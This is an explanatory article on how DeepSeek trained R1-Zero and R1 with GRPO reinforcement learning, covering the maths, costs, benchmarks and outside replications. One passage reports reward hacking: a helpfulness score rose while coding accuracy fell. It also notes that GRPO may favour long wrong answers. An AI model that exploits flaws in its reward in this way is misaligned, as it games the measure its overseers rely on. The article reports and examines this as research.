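Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the egg problem reach the correct answer, 18, and all 16 use the tags correctly. The format reward is then the same for every attempt, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. That leaves only the accuracy rewards, which are 1 for four attempts and 0 for the other twelve.

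The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each of the four correct attempts has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the twelve wrong ones has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely, and gives each correct attempt three times as much weight as each wrong one.

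The same calculation for other groups gives these values:

| Correct out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A single success among 16 attempts is strongly reinforced, while a success on a question the model usually gets right is barely reinforced. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, and the software has to treat 0/0 as zero. The model then learns nothing about which answers are better, even though the system has spent compute on 16 attempts. Attempts that all reach wrong answers can still differ in format, so early in training they might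 teach the model to use the tags.

The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before RL can improve its accuracy. At the start of training, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of AIME problems with one attempt. If its success rate on a question is 15.6%, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.844¹⁶, or about 93%. If its success rate is only 0.1%, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, and finding one success would take 1,000 attempts on average, or about 63 groups of 16.

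The 15.6% is an average over problems of very different difficulty, so the base model's success rate on the hardest ones was probably much lower. But some hard questions become useful during training, once the model occasionally solves them, and easy ones stop being useful once it always gets them right. A question set with a wide range of difficulty can therefore provide useful comparisons for longer.

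### The GRPO objective

The advantages enter a formula called the objective, and training adjusts the model's parameters to increase its value. For each question q, GRPO samples a group of G attempts, o₁ to o_G, and the objective is

J = average over questions of (1/G) Σᵢ { min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢ }

where

ρᵢ = P(oᵢ) / P_old(oᵢ)

Dᵢ = P_ref(oᵢ) / P(oᵢ) − log[P_ref(oᵢ) / P(oᵢ)] − 1

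P(oᵢ) is the probability that the current model writes attempt i in response to the question. P_old is the same probability under the version of the model that produced the attempt, and P_ref is the probability under a saved copy called the reference model. The sum Σ runs over the G attempts in the group, and G was 16 for R1-Zero.

The ratio ρᵢ is an attempt's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, so it starts at 1. Training increases the objective by raising the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one, since both changes increase ρᵢAᵢ. The ratio is necessary because DeepSeek used each large batch of samples for 16 updates, and by the later updates the model differed slightly from the one that had generated them.

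Clipping limits how far these updates can go by raising any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowering any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, a correct attempt stops contributing once it is 20% more likely than when the system sampled it, and a wrong attempt stops contributing once it is 20% less likely, because further changes in those directions no longer affect the objective.

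Taking the minimum keeps the clip from blocking corrections. Suppose an update meant for other questions has made a correct attempt 40% less likely. The clipped term would be 0.8 × 1.73, or 1.38, and would not change if the attempt became slightly more likely. The unclipped term is 0.6 × 1.73, or 1.04. The formula uses this smaller term, so making the attempt more likely again still increases the objective. The technique comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which describes the result as a pessimistic estimate of the unclipped objective.

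DeepSeek seems to have clipped far less tightly than in this example. It gives ε = 10 for the first RL stage of R1, but no value for R1-Zero. With ε = 10, the limits are −9 and 11. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the clip affects only text that has become more than 11 times as likely. DeepSeek reports that a tighter clip removed the learning signal for many tokens and made the model worse, and that a looser one could make training unstable.

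That remark about tokens also suggests that the software computed the ratios token by token, as in Shao and colleagues' original 2024 formula. A ratio for a whole attempt would quickly become unmanageable. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the attempt would become about 21,000 times as likely. The original formula also divided each attempt's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers.

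The last term, βDᵢ, penalizes the current model for drifting from the reference model. Dᵢ is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Dᵢ is zero when the two models give the text the same probability and positive otherwise. If the current model makes a piece of text twice as likely as the reference does, D = 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. DeepSeek set β, the weight of the penalty, to 0.001, so the penalty in this case would be about 0.0002, tiny compared with advantages of around 1.

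DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed R1-Zero's drift without permanently keeping it close to its base model. DeepSeek wanted this flexibility because thousands of updates can take a model far from where it started.

### How GRPO differs from PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, was already common in the RL stage of language-model training. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but changes how it estimates whether an attempt was better than expected.

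PPO trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the reward from any point in an unfinished answer. Halfway through an attempt at the egg problem, the value model might predict a 60% chance of success. If the next few tokens raise the prediction to 80%, PPO can give those tokens credit. GRPO has no value model, so it uses the group's average reward as the expected reward and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A useless detour in a correct solution therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

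The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so removing it saves a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek also argues that the value model's predictions are especially unreliable for long chains of thought. A model may make a mistake and start again 2,000 tokens later, so the first half of a response can be a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right.

PPO and GRPO also apply the drift penalty differently. With language models, PPO usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token. These penalties add up, which can discourage long answers. GRPO puts the penalty in the objective instead of the reward.

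DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion were active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its λ setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions. PPO nearly matched GRPO when λ was raised to 1.0.

λ controls how PPO combines the final reward with the value model's predictions. At 0.95, the weight of the final result shrinks by 5% for every token between it and the token receiving credit. After 100 tokens, less than 1% of it remains, so the early part of a long solution depends almost entirely on the value model. At 1.0, the final result counts in full at every token. The comparison suggests that GRPO made R1-Zero cheaper and easier to train but was not essential to its success. It covers only one small model and one benchmark, however, so it can't show how PPO would have performed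 at R1-Zero's scale.

### The settings of the run

R1-Zero's settings differed greatly from those of DeepSeek's first GRPO experiment, which Shao and colleagues had published less than a year earlier.

| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7-billion-parameter model after SFT | 671-billion-parameter base model |
| Reward | Learned model | Fixed rules |
| Attempts per question | 64 | 16 |
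| Attempts per update | 1,024 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| Weight of drift penalty (β) | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Longest attempt allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. A higher learning rate and a drift penalty 40 times weaker let R1-Zero change much more during training. It could also write at least 32 times as much text per attempt. DeepSeek changed so many things at once that comparing the two projects can't show which change mattered most.

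DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's attempts at a temperature of 1, meaning the system picked each token according to the model's own probabilities, without making likely tokens even more likely. This kept the 16 attempts varied. If they were all the same, they would all get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts. The system generated 8,192 attempts at a time, shuffled them into 16 batches of 512, and used each batch for one update. The 10,400 updates therefore took 650 rounds of sampling and about 5.3 million attempts.

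In each round, one part of the system generated the attempts, another calculated their probabilities under the reference model, a third ran the checks, and a fourth updated the parameters. A few very long attempts could delay the rest of the system, so DeepSeek sped up generation by having the model draft several tokens ahead and then verify them. Running code against test cases was also slow, so the system did this while other stages were still working.

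At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 for the remaining 2,200 steps. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so a low limit discourages long reasoning even when it would have led to a correct answer. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the new limit.

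The published number of epochs, or passes through all the training questions, does not fit the other published figures. Guo and colleagues write that 10,400 steps correspond to 1.6 epochs. At 32 questions per step, the run drew 332,800 questions, counting repeats. That is about 4.2 epochs if the training set contained the 80,000 questions listed, or 3.8 if the 8,000 bug-fixing problems are extra. For 1.6 epochs, the set would have to contain about 208,000 questions.

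The general questions that DeepSeek used for R1 don't explain the difference. Adding all 66,000 of them and another 12,000 about safety brings the total to at most 166,000, which would still mean two passes. Scoring answers to those questions also required learned reward models, which R1-Zero did not use. DeepSeek may have trained R1-Zero on a larger set than it listed, or counted epochs differently. The company released the model's weights, code for running it and samples of the data, but not the full question set. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on each question, or whether repeating the run would take 80,000 checkable questions or more than twice as many.

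### What the run cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 64 machines with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs each, a total of about 101,000 GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the run cost about $202,000. On average, an update took 69 seconds and a single attempt cost slightly less than four cents, including its share of the training.

The $202,000 figure excludes the cost of the base model. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base and extending the length of text it could handle took 2.783 million GPU hours, or about $5.6 million at the same price per GPU hour, so RL added less than 4% to the GPU hours. The cost table also has no entry for the tests DeepSeek ran before the final run, which used a model with about 30 billion parameters and older A100 GPUs, or for its unsuccessful attempts with smaller models, process rewards and tree search. The figure also excludes salaries and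 the cost of collecting the questions. It is therefore an estimate of what repeating the run would cost someone who already had the base model, the questions and a working method.

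## What the R1-Zero training run showed

Over the 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. With a majority vote, the trained model scored 86.7%. OpenAI had reported that o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt and 83.3% with a majority vote. Without any SFT, DeepSeek had matched o1 on the exam that OpenAI used for both of its scaling charts.

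The low starting score may exaggerate the gain in mathematical ability, since a base model can lose marks by failing to answer the question. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, is a fairer comparison because it was trained from the same base model with its own SFT and RL. Guo and colleagues report its AIME score as 39.2%, about half of R1-Zero's.

### Two versions of the score

The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports a pass@1 of 71.0% for R1-Zero on AIME. The *Nature* version reports 77.9%, and neither version explains the difference. The GPQA Diamond score also rose between versions, from 73.3% to 75.8%. Three other scores did not change: 95.9% on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH dataset), a Codeforces rating of 1,444, and 50.0% on LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming-contest problems).

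DeepSeek may have retested the same model on AIME and GPQA, since a later checkpoint would probably have changed all five scores. Random variation between samples would not normally move an average over this many attempts by seven points, which suggests that a test setting also changed. The majority-vote score is 86.7% in both versions, or 26 of the 30 problems in the two 2024 exams. The vote can stay right on the same 26 problems while single attempts become more reliable, because each vote is scored only as right or wrong.

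The model may also have seen the problems before, since the 2024 exams took place before the base model's data cutoff in July of that year. DeepSeek took its mathematical RL questions from competitions held before 2023, and it removed any pretraining text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution. This filter eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't catch paraphrased problems. The 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO) provides better evidence because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it and V3 scored 43.2%, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

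### Easy problems first, then hard ones

Guo and colleagues also tracked R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH problems at five difficulty levels. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5, the hardest, from about 55% to 90%.

The share of wrong answers fell by a factor of about four and a half on both level 4 and level 5 problems, from 22% to 5% on level 4 and from 45% to 10% on level 5. The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes the improvement on level 5 as the most dramatic, but the hardest problems also left the most room to improve.

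The order of the gains fits how GRPO works, because questions the model always gets right stop contributing to training. R1-Zero had much more room to improve in programming, where it solved 98% of the easy problems on LiveCodeBench, 59% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones.

### Longer answers

R1-Zero's average answer grew throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not depend on length, so DeepSeek took the growth as a sign that longer reasoning helped the model. Answer length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, so the January paper's claim that the increase in length was "not the result of external adjustments" is not quite true of the whole run.

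The jump limits what can be inferred about scaling from the training curve. The last fifth of the run used a different setting from the rest, so the curve does not show what more training alone would have achieved. DeepSeek plotted accuracy against the number of updates, and each update required more compute as answers grew longer, so the curve would flatten sooner if it were plotted against compute.

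The training algorithm may also have lengthened the answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the original GRPO formula penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so the model can learn to write longer wrong answers without reasoning any better.

### The "aha moment"

The most famous output of the run comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which is asked to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and arrives at x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

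The January paper presents this as a model learning to give a problem more thought by re-evaluating its first approach, and calls it an aha moment for the researchers too. The excerpt is weaker evidence of a breakthrough than that description suggests. The algebra shown before the interruption is correct. The fourth-degree equation splits into two quadratics, and only one of its four roots, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original equation. After the interruption, the model repeats its first step and considers squaring again. DeepSeek left out some of the text before the interruption, where the model may have made a mistake, and ended the excerpt before the answer, so readers can't tell whether the model needed to start over or whether doing so helped.

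The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* also uses "aha moment" to refer to a sudden increase in the use of "wait". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that, after peer review, DeepSeek reduced anthropomorphic descriptions and added technical detail.

The added detail includes counts of ten words that three people at DeepSeek chose as possible signs of reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The model's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

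### What word counts can show

The counts show that R1-Zero's writing changed, and roughly when. But they are totals, and the answers were getting longer. A model that writes five times as much text in the same style will produce five times as many uses of "but". The late surge in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so the model may have had more room to repeat an existing habit. Liu and colleagues found that the base model occasionally wrote "wait" and "aha" before any RL.

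A word on the list also doesn't necessarily mean that the model reconsidered anything. In the egg problem, a model could write "wait, let me check: 16 − 3 − 4 is 9" and carry on as before. Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions and found more self-reflection than in the base model, but answers containing it were not necessarily more accurate.

*EDGE-GRPO* (2025) reports a stronger result for other models. In both base models and models trained with RL, answers containing phrases such as "check again" were less accurate than the model's average. Two models distilled from R1 were the exception. The lower accuracy does not prove that reflection does harm, because models may reflect more on problems they find hard. A separate test partly avoids this issue by making models reflect on answers that were already wrong. Most models then reached the right answer less than 5% of the time,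 and even those distilled from R1 did so less than 10% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million chains of thought from hundreds of training checkpoints, looking for places where a model changed its approach in the middle of an answer. Such changes were rare, did not become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy. However, deliberately triggering a change when the model was very uncertain reliably improved it.

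Large gains can also occur without the word "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 zero-RL runs on base models that almost never used it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one of the trained models adopted the word. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B improved from 10.8% to 91.4%, although the prompt template had kept the base model's score low, and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Kou and colleagues conclude that the frequency of such a word can't by itself show that RL taught a model to reason. They also warn against using a language model to judge whether a passage contains a real revision, since automated judges can reverse the trends that human readers find.

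The evidence that R1-Zero's accuracy rose is much stronger than the evidence that it rose because the model learned to catch its own mistakes. The model may have learned to do this, but testing that would require comparing its accuracy with and without the reflection.

### What the model did badly

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages. The rewards depended only on the final answer and the tags, so training did not discourage the mixing.

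The model also followed instructions poorly. IF-Eval tests whether a model obeys requirements about the form of its output. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on it, compared with 58.6% for its base model and 86.1% for V3. Training on checkable problems seems to have made the model worse at this task.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to open-ended requests, R1-Zero won 24.7% of its comparisons, while V3 won 70.0%. Part of this gap may come from how the answers were presented. To avoid favouring long answers, DeepSeek gave GPT-4 Turbo only the summary that follows the chain of thought, and R1-Zero's summary contained only the final answer.

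R1-Zero scored 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, far below V3's 49.6%. But on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, it scored slightly higher than V3, 43.2% to 42.0%. The model had to write its edits in a particular format on Aider, so its low score there may be due as much to trouble with the format as to trouble with programming.

Some scores outside mathematics and code fell, but on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1-Zero scored 30.3%, compared with 20.1% for the base model and 24.9% for V3. Scores fell most on tasks that depended on how the model presented its answer, which the RL rewards had covered only through the tags.

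### How DeepSeek turned R1-Zero into R1

To make a more usable model, DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and alternated SFT with RL. It began with thousands of reasoning questions, sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the solutions in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 translated any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these examples, which it calls "cold-start" data, to produce a checkpoint called Dev1.

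The annotators' rewriting also gave R1 much of its personality. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, but DeepSeek wanted R1 to use "I" in its reasoning because users found that more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. They say it reflects DeepSeek's choices rather than human-like intelligence that the model acquired by itself.

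DeepSeek then produced Dev2 by running RL on Dev1 with largely the same settings as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward stopped language mixing from getting worse during RL. Performance stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in programming.

For the second round of SFT, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the RL-trained model and another 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. It fine-tuned the original base model on all of them to produce Dev3. It then produced R1 with a final RL stage of 1,700 updates, which combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The RL for R1 took about 41,000 GPU hours and creating the SFT data took another 5,000, excluding the 101,000 hours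 used for R1-Zero, whose solutions the process relied on.

The scores after each stage show what it contributed. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings.

| | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 (SFT) | Dev2 (RL) | Dev3 (SFT) | R1 (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, pass@1 | 43.2 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
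| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

The extra stages fixed most of R1-Zero's weaknesses. The IF-Eval score recovered as soon as the model had been trained to imitate the rewritten solutions. The Aider score improved most after the second round of SFT, which included software engineering, and the AlpacaEval score improved most in the final RL stage. R1 was also much better than R1-Zero at contest programming. DeepSeek describes the final stage's gains in code and mathematics as marginal, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in that stage.

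R1's extra training stages added little to R1-Zero's performance in mathematics and science. R1 scored two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and lower on CNMO and GPQA. The January paper says that using cold-start data gave better performance than R1-Zero, but Dev2, which had been through the cold start and a round of RL, scored below R1-Zero on all three benchmarks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cold start, because Dev2's training also included the language reward and never raised the length limit to 65,536 tokens. Still, these scores give little reason to think that R1-Zero needed human-written examples to become good at mathematics.

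The base model scored 15.6% on AIME. Training it to imitate a few thousand rewritten solutions produced Dev1, which scored 59.0% before any RL of its own. A small set of examples could pass on much of what R1-Zero had gained over millions of attempts.

### Distillation against RL on a smaller model

DeepSeek tested this more directly with Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one copy with RL on mathematics, code and science questions for over 10,000 updates, using nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero. It trained another copy using only SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's second round.

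| | Qwen2.5-32B with RL | Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, cons@64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, leading by more than 25 points in single-attempt accuracy on AIME. Even a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5% on AIME, higher than the much larger model trained with RL. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the better way to improve small models, but that going beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

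That advice makes sense for someone who already has R1's outputs. But the comparison does not show that distillation takes less compute overall, because the training examples came from a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained with RL. The 47.0% score comes from one recipe on one base model, so it does not set a limit on what RL can do with a 32-billion-parameter model. The two methods can also be combined. In the January paper, DeepSeek reports that applying RL to the distilled models produced significant further gains, but gives no scores.

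DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. It chose this model to make sure that the base had not learned from a reasoning model's output. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The gain on the 2025 exam is especially useful evidence because the problems did not exist when Alibaba released the model. These results also qualify DeepSeek's remark that its early RL runs on small models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

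### Where more optimization did not help

DeepSeek failed to improve training with process rewards or tree search, though both methods could still help a finished model. A process reward model was good at choosing the best of several answers, but in large-scale RL its benefits were small compared with the extra computation.

For the tree search, DeepSeek had the model mark off its reasoning steps with tags, and a second model judged the unfinished answers. DeepSeek trained both models on the solutions the search found, then repeated the process. The search could improve answers from a fixed model, but the repeated rounds did not keep making the model better. DeepSeek published no scores for either method, so readers can't judge how close either came to working or whether a better implementation would have succeeded.

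Guo and colleagues published a chart of RL going wrong with a learned reward, which came from a model trained to estimate how helpful an answer was. To create the training data for this reward model, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times in randomized order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not just learn to prefer longer ones.

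Despite these precautions, the helpfulness score rose over roughly 700 updates while pass@1 on Codeforces problems fell. The chart's pass@1 axis runs only from 28% to 36%, so the fall was at most a few points. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Their chart does not fully establish that, because the model could also have lost programming ability as it learned to write more helpful answers. The chart does not include human ratings that could show which explanation is right.

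More RL improved the score it was optimizing but made the model worse at something else DeepSeek cared about. The company says scaling up RL remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing. In R1's final RL stage, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 updates.

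## Replications by other groups

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero and R1, six smaller distilled models and the code for running them. Anyone with enough hardware could test the finished models; the example in *DeepSeek-R1* is written for 16 H800 GPUs. Repeating the training was much harder, because DeepSeek kept its training code private and published only samples of its questions. Other groups had to rebuild the method from DeepSeek's description to find out whether it worked elsewhere.

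### What the reviewers said

R1 appears to be the first major language model to undergo peer review, according to Scientific American. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, welcomed the precedent because it is hard for outsiders to assess a system's risks if its developer does not share most of the process. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Tunstall couldn't rule this out completely, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe was probably good enough without those outputs.

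Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, also praised DeepSeek's openness but was more cautious about what the run had shown. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he stressed that the method needs a base model that already guesses fairly well. He also objected to reading the chain of thought as a record of how the model solves a problem. He argued that rewarding only the outcome can't show that the model has learned a sound process.

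*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* that criticized the peer-reviewed paper for its opaque account of its training data and the difficulty of reproducing its results.

Tunstall's argument depends on the replications, which vary in how much they can prove. A run that starts from a model distilled from R1 shows that RL can improve a model that already reasons at length, but not that RL can produce this reasoning. Even a run on a base model leaves some doubt if nobody outside the company that trained it knows what was in the pretraining data.

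### Reproducing DeepSeek's result on a smaller model

By May 2025, there were enough attempts to match DeepSeek's models with open data for Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) to survey them in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists some of the best known, including Hugging Face's Open-R1, which set out to rebuild the entire pipeline, and TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, which tried to reproduce R1-Zero's behaviour at low cost.

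Few groups could afford RL on a 671-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's own experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, which had reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 with RL alone, was a more practical target. Qwen2.5-32B was public, so other groups could start from the same base model.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried this in *DAPO*. Their first run, with plain GRPO, reached only 30%. They noted that other groups had run into similar difficulties and suggested that DeepSeek's January paper had left out critical details. They then changed the algorithm step by step until it reached 50%.

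| Version of the algorithm, with changes added in order | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Two of the changes concern answers cut off at the length limit. The plain version treated these answers as wrong, so sound reasoning could be penalized just for being long. Yu and colleagues first excluded cut-off answers from the update, then added a penalty that grows from zero at 16,384 tokens to its maximum of −1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

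Yu and colleagues changed the clipping because, in the plain run, the model's attempts at some questions soon became nearly identical. They attributed this to the usual limit of ε = 0.2, under which a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its contribution to the training objective stops growing, while a token already at 90% has no effective limit. They raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit could push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

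This may be one of the details they were missing. Six months later, Guo and colleagues disclosed that R1's first RL stage used an ε of 10, which would let the same token rise from 1% to 11%. If DeepSeek used a similar value on Qwen2.5-32B, the usual setting could explain part of the 17-point gap. Yu and colleagues tried a much smaller increase, which added only two points, so their result can't show how large that part was.

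Plain GRPO divides by answer length, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts for a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Weighting all tokens equally added only a point to the score, but Yu and colleagues found that it made training more stable.

The largest gain came from replacing uninformative questions. As training went on, the model solved more questions on all 16 attempts, so Yu and colleagues kept sampling until every question in the batch had at least one right and one wrong attempt. They report that generating the extra text barely affected overall training time, because most of the waiting was for a few very long answers.

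Yu and colleagues released their code and the 17,000 mathematics questions they used for training. To make the answers easy to check, they had a language model rewrite questions so that the answer was a whole number. For instance, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question included the form of that answer, k − m√n, and asked for k + m + n, which is 19.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at StepFun and Tsinghua University reached a similar score with an older algorithm, standard PPO. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and set λ to 1.0. DeepSeek had found that PPO nearly matched GRPO at this setting on a small model, and this run extended the finding to a larger model and harder problems.

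Hu and colleagues also removed the format reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They used 129,000 questions in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, excluding proofs and multiple-choice questions. After 1,100 steps, they trained for another 100 steps on about 13,000 questions that the model had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts. When they trained only on a limited academic dataset such as MATH, performance soon stopped improving.

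Both groups claimed to be more efficient than DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues reported using half as many training steps, and Hu and colleagues a tenth as many, but the amount of work in a step differed between runs.

| | DeepSeek's run | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | Modified GRPO | PPO |
| Attempts per question | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Attempts per update | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
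| Updates | Over 10,000 | About 5,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts used in training | Over 5.1 million | About 2.6 million | About 9.8 million |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 47.0% | 50% | About 48% |

The totals in the fifth row are the product of the two rows above it, assuming DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's batch size for its Qwen run. By this count, Open-Reasoner-Zero used almost twice as many attempts as DeepSeek. DAPO used about half as many as DeepSeek, but its total leaves out attempts that were generated and then discarded. Answer lengths also differed, so none of these figures measures RL compute directly. The runs confirm that DeepSeek's score can be reproduced, but they don't show that either group reached it with a tenth or half of the computation.

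### Beyond one base model

Three successes on Qwen2.5-32B could be due to something particular to that model, especially since Qwen models respond to RL in unusual ways. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) addressed this by applying zero-RL to ten base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models as well as Qwen ones. Each training run used about 8,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, which were much easier than DeepSeek's.

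Accuracy and answer length rose for most of the models, but the results varied with the base model. A strict format reward held back weaker models by penalizing their formatting before they had learned to solve the problems. Training also suffered when the questions were too hard for the model. Longer answers did not always include more checking of earlier steps, so an increase in length was not a reliable sign that a model had begun to verify its work.

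In November 2025 Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released Olmo 3 together with its pretraining data. Other researchers can search that data for test problems or worked reasoning, which they can't do with Qwen or DeepSeek-V3. Ai2 also published zero-RL runs on the 7-billion-parameter base model in mathematics, code, instruction following and a mixture of tasks. For this question, the model is useful mainly as a controlled starting point, since runs on a 7-billion-parameter model can't show what happens at R1-Zero's size.

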